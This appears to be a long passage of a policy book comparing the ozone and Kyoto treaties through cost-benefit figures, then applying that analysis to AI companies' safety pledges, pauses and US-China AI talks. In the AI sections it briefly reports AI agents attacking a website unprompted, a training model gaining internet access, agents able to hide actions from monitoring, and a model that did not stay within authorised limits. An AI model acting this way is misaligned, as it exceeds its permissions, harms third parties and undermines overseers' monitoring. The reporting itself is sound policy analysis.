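| Montreal, everyone takes part | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
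| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

(The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. The zero is Sunstein's own rough assumption.)

Acting alone on ozone would have brought Americans about $65 in benefits for every dollar they spent, and acting with everyone else would have brought about $170. Kyoto would have brought them about 4 cents per dollar. Given these returns, almost any president would have accepted the ozone treaty, and very few would have fought for Kyoto.

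Acting alone looked worthwhile to the United States mainly because it would have delayed the damage. The EPA projected that the world would lose half its ozone by 2100 if nobody acted, 49 per cent if only the United States did, and about 1 per cent with the treaty. So Americans had good reasons both to start alone and to bring in everyone else.

The figures depend heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $370 billion today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, but less than $8 billion at 5 per cent. The EPA used a fairly low rate and counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165, both of which made action look more worthwhile. A lower rate would also have made Kyoto look better, so the two treaties' figures are not strictly comparable.

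Even so, modest corrections to the estimates would not close the gap. If the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained more than six times what it spent by cutting CFCs on its own. Kyoto's benefits to Americans would have had to be 27 times larger to cover its costs.

Kyoto's costs were also uncertain. The United States might have paid $91 billion with free worldwide permit trading, or $852 billion with no effective trading. One Clinton administration study estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 per household. The estimated benefits were small mainly because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. They would look larger if Kyoto had led to a stronger treaty, or if abrupt warming was more likely than analysts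 thought.

On these figures, a leader who cared about everyone equally would also have rejected Kyoto, so the United States' rejection does not show that its leaders did not care about foreigners. The treaty would have cost the world about $120 billion more than it was worth. The United States would have lost $313 billion, while the rest of the world would have gained about $190 billion, more than half of it from selling permits. To accept the treaty, an American president would have had to value a dollar gained by a foreigner at 1.6 times a dollar lost by an American.

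Sunstein concedes that both decisions are consistent with a United States that acts for the good of the whole world. He doubts that it does, because the White House study that helped win support for the ozone treaty counted only American costs and benefits. He also cites an estimate that American laws treat a foreign life as worth one two-hundredth of an American one, which would be a *w* of 0.005 in the earlier models.

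These calculations apply to Kyoto as written, and Sunstein thinks a better climate treaty that included developing countries would be well worth having. Concern for foreigners could matter much more for such a treaty. In the estimates he uses, warming of 2.5 °C would cost India nearly 5 per cent of its income, but the United States 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent, so the two largest emitters had comparatively little to lose. Orszag and Dinan (2008) add that cheaper ways of cutting emissions would lower the total cost but would probably not change which countries benefit.

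### How much individuals changed

Ronald Reagan was not known for protecting the environment, and for two years after his election in 1980 the United States did little about CFCs. In 1982 its delegates even said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned CFC sprays. The next year Reagan replaced the head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, with William Ruckelshaus, and the United States began to support international controls. Sunstein thinks the appointment contributed to this change. But the United States was only asking other countries to ban sprays it had already banned, so it had to give up very little.

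In 1987 Reagan's officials disagreed about whether to seek deep cuts or only a freeze. A White House cost-benefit study found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. People have often wondered whether Reagan was influenced by having had skin cancer himself, but the study's influence is better documented.

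Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, pushed hard for a strong treaty. The Americans wanted cuts of 95 per cent, the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they settled on cuts of 50 per cent. Edward Parson, a historian of the negotiations whom Sunstein quotes, gives most of the credit for this deep cut to activist American officials who held an extreme position for months. This seems right, because the benefits to the United States explain why it wanted a treaty, but the negotiators could easily have stopped at a freeze. Individuals probably made the first cuts larger and earlier, and a few years matter when the gases last a century. But three years later the members agreed to a complete phase-out, so they might well have strengthened a weaker first treaty to the same point.

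Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, is a better test. Her government resisted strong controls before Montreal, then changed its mind and hosted a large ozone conference in London in 1989. By then ICI had realised it could make money from substitutes too, so it is hard to separate her conviction from the company's interests. But that November she also warned the UN about global warming, well before most leaders took it seriously. She brought the same conviction to both problems, but countries agreed within a year to phase out CFCs completely, while the 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions.

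Al Gore cared more about climate change than almost any other American politician of his time, and as vice-president he played an important part in the Kyoto negotiations. But five months before they ended, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto but never asked the Senate to ratify it. Whether Gore could have changed this if he had won the presidency in 2000 is unclear. Sunstein thinks a skilful and determined president might conceivably have persuaded the country, but no senator publicly supported ratification.

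Presidents have had more influence over the Paris Agreement, which they can join or leave without a Senate vote. They have also differed openly about whose losses to count. Under Barack Obama, officials estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $40, counting damage worldwide. In Donald Trump's first term, officials counted mainly damage within the United States and estimated between $1 and $7. This is close to an experiment in changing *w*, although the two administrations also used different discount rates. The new estimate changed which regulations passed a cost-benefit test, but the next president could reverse it.

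In 2022, the US Senate voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a treaty that will slow global warming. It extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. American chemical companies had new substitutes to sell and wanted the treaty, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) treats the amendment as proof that quick action on short-lived climate pollutants is possible. CFCs also trap heat, and Barrett reports that the original Montreal Protocol reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four or five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

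### Whether climate is simply the harder problem

Climate negotiators faced a harder problem than the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to copy it. Magraw (2008) argues that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more people have to do about it. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were well placed to make the replacements, whereas coal-mining companies had no such advantage in making solar panels. To stop carbon dioxide from accumulating, the world must eventually cut net emissions to zero. That means replacing power stations, cars, boilers and steelworks, and a coal plant built today may run for 40 or 50 years.

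A trade ban is also harder to design for greenhouse gases. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but two identical steel beams may have caused very different emissions, depending on the source of the electricity used to make them. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products made with CFCs as well as those containing them, but dropped the idea as impracticable. Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on all imports from outsiders, so they would not have to measure the emissions from making each product. His analysis assumes that outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that if outsiders can retaliate, the game is more likely to remain a prisoner's dilemma. The European Union is trying a narrower measure, a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which came into full force in January 2026.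 China and India have objected to it.

Cheaper technology has given governments a reason to cut emissions regardless of what other governments do, which the treaties did not. Solar power and batteries both cost about 90 per cent less than they did in 2010. In much of the world a new solar farm is now cheaper than a new coal plant, so even a government that cares only about its own people's electricity bills has a reason to choose solar. China, which had no Kyoto target, installs more solar power than any other country, and about half the new cars sold there can run on batteries. As with CFCs, a good substitute changed the incentives more than any appeal to conscience had.

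But governments helped make solar power cheap. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who generated solar electricity, and German households paid for this through their bills. The guarantees created a large market, Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, and the price of panels fell for everyone. Sunstein had mentioned in 2007 that a country acting alone might set off this kind of innovation, but he called it a gamble. Many German politicians wanted to protect the climate, though they also had other motives, including jobs. Germany's emissions were too small for its own cuts to make much difference, but by helping to lower the price of solar power, it made switching to solar more worthwhile even for countries whose leaders had made no commitments.

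So far, much of the new solar power has met growing demand instead of replacing coal, which is why emissions could reach a record in 2025. Batteries are still too heavy for long flights, and clean steel usually costs more than ordinary steel. An airline or steelmaker that pays extra to cut its emissions can lose business to one that does not.

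## AI companies founded to be careful

An AI company that spends months on extra safety tests risks losing business to less careful competitors, just as an airline that pays extra for clean fuel risks losing business to airlines that don't. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic understood this and said they would put safety first anyway. Their companies are the AI industry's closest test of better-intentioned leaders, who care about everyone and not just their own shareholders.

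### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. They announced that it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for investors. Musk and Altman had also worried that Google, which bought the leading laboratory DeepMind in 2014, would build superhuman AI first.

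In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other careful project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

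If every company kept such a promise, the one in second place would have no reason to cut corners near the end of the race. This would be like reducing enmity to zero in Armstrong's model. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and a company in a race can usually find something careless about its rival. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough, but staying there soon cost more than donors would give.

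In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a profit-making company under the charity's control, and Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion to it. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times their investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes both the cap and the charter's promise as ways to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

Neither OpenAI's profit cap nor its promise to step aside survived the competition. The cap ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, although the charity still appoints the corporation's directors. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles left out the promise. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that OpenAI had cut its mission statement in 2024 to a single sentence that did not mention safety.

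Altman has given a reason that could justify dropping the promise. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Helping the leading company to finish first would do the opposite. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI could have considered it when it wrote the charter in 2018. Instead, it dropped the promise just as another company was becoming a plausible candidate for its help. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September.

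### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Brockman, whom the four also removed as chairman. The board had the legal right to do this. Investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to the charity's mission rather than to profit.

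By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

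The directors could dismiss the chief executive, choose new directors and, on paper, control everything the company owned, but they could not decide where its employees worked. Microsoft supplied the computers and already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much the same work there. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, but any successor needed what selectorate theory would call a much larger coalition, made up of researchers and investors, to run the company.

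Emmett Shear, whom OpenAI's board chose to replace Sam Altman in November 2023, wanted AI to develop much more slowly. He had written that September that if the current speed was ten, the world should aim for one or two. He was chief executive for only about three days, too short a time to show whether he could have slowed development.

Sutskever later testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, another director, Helen Toner, replied that this could be consistent with its mission. This makes sense for a charity that exists to benefit humanity, if the company it controls has become a danger. But if OpenAI had collapsed, its employees would have taken what they knew to a company that was not controlled by a charity. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have been close to what the charter promised, but the companies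 did not merge.

Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of whether better leaders would slow a race. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The directors no longer trusted Altman to be honest, and they explained so little that employees had few reasons to side with them. A board with a clear argument about safety and a successor the staff respected might have kept more employees, but it would still have needed them to stay.

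### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, including the work on its GPT-3 model. He and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which they hoped would take the dangers of AI more seriously. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $4.5 billion by July 2025, up from nothing in 2021. In November 2026 the company raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale on record.

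Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts applicants who want to work at a company like that. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The method works best for a leading company because more people want to work there, but he admits that a leader also speeds up everyone else.

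In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them.

Early in 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, he ordered more tests and later described the decision as painful. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had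 feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei acted well, but a week's delay is little evidence of what he would have done if the tests had gone badly.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the same kind of commitment problem the builder had with the homeowner. Anthropic made the promise while it was small and behind its competitors, when keeping it looked cheap, and withdrew it once keeping it might have cost billions.

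Anthropic's defence is that a lone pause would not make anyone safer. In June, its essay *When AI builds itself* argued that one company stopping would mainly change who leads. An example with made-up numbers shows when this is right. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first superhuman AI. The careful one has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance. The overall risk is about 17 per cent. If the careful company drops out and the others carry on as before, the risk rises to 20 per cent.

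But if Anthropic's absence lets the others relax enough to reduce their own risk to 15 per cent, the overall risk also falls to 15 per cent. So the argument depends on how much rivals respond, and Amodei's other argument is that they respond strongly to what Anthropic does. The two views are compatible if companies will copy cheap practices but not expensive ones, but then the race to the top can spread only cheap safety measures.

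The argument also applies to anyone who thinks they are the careful one. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each of them may have been sincere, but each added a company to the race. In Armstrong's model, a race with more teams tends to be more dangerous. To make up for this, a well-meaning newcomer would have to be much more careful than the others or set a very influential example.

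### Doubts about motives

Many critics do not believe the companies are sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The journalist Albergotti (2025) reported this in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, but thought the concern of Anthropic's leaders was real. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but says that by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

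Karpf also grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that Amodei should not set the pace, because Anthropic was in the lead, was about to sell shares, and was advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. Any slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he argues that capture usually takes years and happens behind closed doors, while the whole public is watching the debate about AI. His argument is fair for the present debate but weaker for the detailed rules that might follow, because few people will read them.

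Anthropic can point to one sacrifice in its defence. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's estimate that the delay probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. That estimate needs some caution because Amodei is judging his own sacrifice. But a company that cared only about money would have had an obvious reason to sell the model sooner.

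### Attempts to slow down together

Companies have talked about joint limits for years. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers might agree to limit the annual growth rate of AI capabilities, and six months later Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out serious cyberattacks, so developers could not have used the time to learn how to control dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about research, but companies and governments could have used the time to work out how to make and verify an agreement.

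The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that a pause would require, but they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which had 1,224 signatures when thezvi published the post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

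The signatories, though numerous, had different views on slowing AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he believed a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another company, preferred that the laboratories design the system themselves before the government stepped in.

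In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He pointed to two recent changes: AI was starting to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without being asked.

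Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, but for rather different things. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but thought research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead hold back what they released, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his own proposal for a body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown (Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes both replies).

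Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed a few days after the essay appeared. He suggested that the industry had no need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If every company will hold back a dangerous model for its own reasons, cooperation is unnecessary. That is plausible when the company would pay for the damage itself, through lawsuits or lost customers, but much less plausible when the danger is a small chance of a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt it, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, however much harm the catastrophe does.

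#### The law against cartels

Even if the companies agreed completely, the law might not let them act on their agreement. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is the classic example. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, and said anyone who thought competition was too dangerous should take the argument to Congress.

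OpenAI similarly asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*, which cites Wired. Congress was also considering a bill to give AI companies clearer protection when they work together on safety.

Antitrust law applies here for good reason, because a safety agreement and a cartel can look identical from outside. If AI companies could legally agree to release fewer models, they might do it to save money and call it caution. According to UA.News, Albergotti has pointed out that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially, because each more powerful model costs far more than the last and investors want a profit. A government that approved such an agreement, or required it by law, could at least ask whether the public benefited.

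#### The White House accord and after

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may help with verification, because auditors could find out whether a company is doing what it claims. But it does not protect a company that slows down from competitors that don't.

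The companies have also found it hard to fully keep their promise of employee-like access. thezvi praised them for letting evaluators in, but wrote in December that they were withholding some of the promised access to protect valuable secrets. Even partial access has been useful. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that a weakness in OpenAI's systems could have let its agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

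In late November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring each company's progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's own test, the logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. On the usual definition, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece has risen from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people can monitor their models better.

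Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity as a safety metric would give companies a clearer limit than a promise to be responsible, but they would first have to agree on how to measure it. The scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Pachocki acknowledges that different companies use different data and a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without improving its score. No other developer had agreed to the proposal, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Publishing the scores also shows rivals how close they are, which in Armstrong's model can make a race more dangerous.

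On 30 November, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published new proposals within a few hours of each other. Amodei wants Congress to require independent tests and to let officials block dangerous models. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

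Amodei's plan deals better with a rival that doesn't want to cooperate, but it relies on the regulator. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on making the officials trustworthy.

### Companies that paused alone

While the companies were asking for agreements, they also stopped some of their own work. This makes it possible to test the claim that nobody can slow down alone.

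| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Later-stage training of models meant for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Products already on sale |
| OpenAI, October | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved with no new date | Work on later models |
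| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training for its next main model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

Taken literally, the claim is false. OpenAI stopped work that mattered to it twice in two months, without waiting for anyone else. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own for these decisions. It paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September after a model in training got limited access to the internet. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI got most of the benefit of fixing the problem, much as the countries that cut CFCs early got most of the benefit of those cuts. A long pause to let the whole world prepare for superhuman AI would be different, because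 one company would bear the losses while everyone shared the benefit.

Altman and Brockman say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. OpenAI does estimate that its new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for training.

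Anthropic's delay is closer to a real test. Amodei says no incident caused it, and the company wanted better security and better-behaved models before starting. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse.

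Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. This is true, but the newsletter also found some evidence that the delay is real. In October, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would be illegal. It is harder to tell whether the delay hurt the company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the company joined a stock index that many funds have to copy on the same day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

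Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by delaying six weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Yet Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is little more than a tenth of a year.

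Rivals did not stop when these companies did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, midway through OpenAI's 11-day pause, though OpenAI had apparently not announced the pause yet. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although Hassabis had called Amodei's September essay the right path forward. Google may have tested the models thoroughly, so these releases do not prove that it was careless, but they do show that it saw no need to wait.

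Altman matched the promise about evaluators almost at once, but no company has promised to match another's delay. This fits the idea that the race to the top spreads measures that require little sacrifice more easily than those that require a lot. Part of the explanation may be that companies don't know whether other laboratories follow comparable safety standards. Altman and Brockman complain that they increasingly have to make safety decisions without this knowledge, and in an assurance game that uncertainty is enough to stop even a willing company from waiting.

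The evidence does not show that a company that holds back is bound to lose its place. Anthropic delayed Mythos for four months, and in September Karpf still thought it was winning. It may have been able to delay without losing its place because it was ahead, which is the condition it wrote into its policy in February. In 2022 it held Claude back with no such lead, and OpenAI took the market. Nobody has yet tried a pause of a year. Anthropic says it will extend its present delay if its safety work has not gone well enough by January, when its rivals may have newer models than they had in November.

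## The United States and China on advanced AI

The last step in Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI is an agreement between democracies and authoritarian governments, which would have to include China. American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI since 2023, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Both presidents say they get on very well, but their governments compete over AI and the chips it needs. The talks are therefore a test of how much a friendship between leaders can achieve.

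| Meeting | What the two sides agreed about AI |
|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 (Biden and Xi) | To hold talks between officials on the dangers |
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | Nothing that either side announced |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | To hold a dialogue between the two governments |
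| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | To hold another round of the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans should be involved in military decisions, according to the American side |

None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, how quickly it may build one, or how many chips it may use.

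### A limit that looked like a trap

The Los Angeles Times interviewed four people who attended the Geneva talks. The Americans had come to discuss AI that escapes human control. The Chinese officials treated this danger as academic and soon turned to American export controls, which since 2022 had barred Chinese companies from buying the most powerful AI chips. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap".

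The United States was already limiting the chips that China could buy, and talks about the dangers of AI might lead to limits on what China did with the chips it could still buy. Each policy may have had its own honest reason, but both would help keep the United States ahead.

Sullivan also thinks that Chinese leaders were less interested than Americans in artificial general intelligence, and so saw runaway AI as a remote worry. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, says that China sees several races instead of one and focuses on using AI in factories and robots. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China chose this focus. If he is right, China is in the same race as the United States but is behind. He says that the heads of China's top laboratories complain about a shortage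 of computing power, and that some think they may never catch up.

The Los Angeles Times describes the Lima agreement as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* describes a narrower commitment, that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire. Nuclear command and control also includes radar warnings, communications and lists of targets, so under the narrower version an AI system could still warn a president of incoming missiles, and he might have a few minutes to decide whether to fire. The agreement was probably easy to reach, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

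### Why Trump returned to the talks

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but says it did not seem particularly interested. By May 2026 the White House wanted an emergency channel with China. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems. Trump and Xi had both been in office a year earlier, but their governments' beliefs about the danger had since changed, and this did more for the talks than Sullivan's advice.

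According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

After the Beijing summit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of the regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Including it in the trade talks may have made it easier to treat safety as another bargaining issue, along with tariffs.

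Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the incident channel and a further round of talks in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The governments use different names for the talks. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

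On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the speech. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), also announces an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention military decisions.

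That part comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These are different promises, and neither specifies what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour would count as involved, even though he has only 36 seconds for each.

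Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. China may well have agreed to it, because Xi's words about human control are broad enough to cover it. But since the understanding appears in only one side's account, that side would have weak grounds to complain if the other ignored it.

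BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is unconfirmed, as BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and neither the official Chinese account nor Bloomberg's report of the summit uses the phrase.

### Friendship and the chip rule

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, were on either side of him. Their departments had helped draft the new restrictions on China's access to chips that the Commerce Department had issued three days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

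Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them from data centres in other countries. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, an American rule of 16 November is meant to stop this. Suppliers need an American licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get approval. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. It exempts some ordinary commercial uses, such as recommending products to online shoppers.

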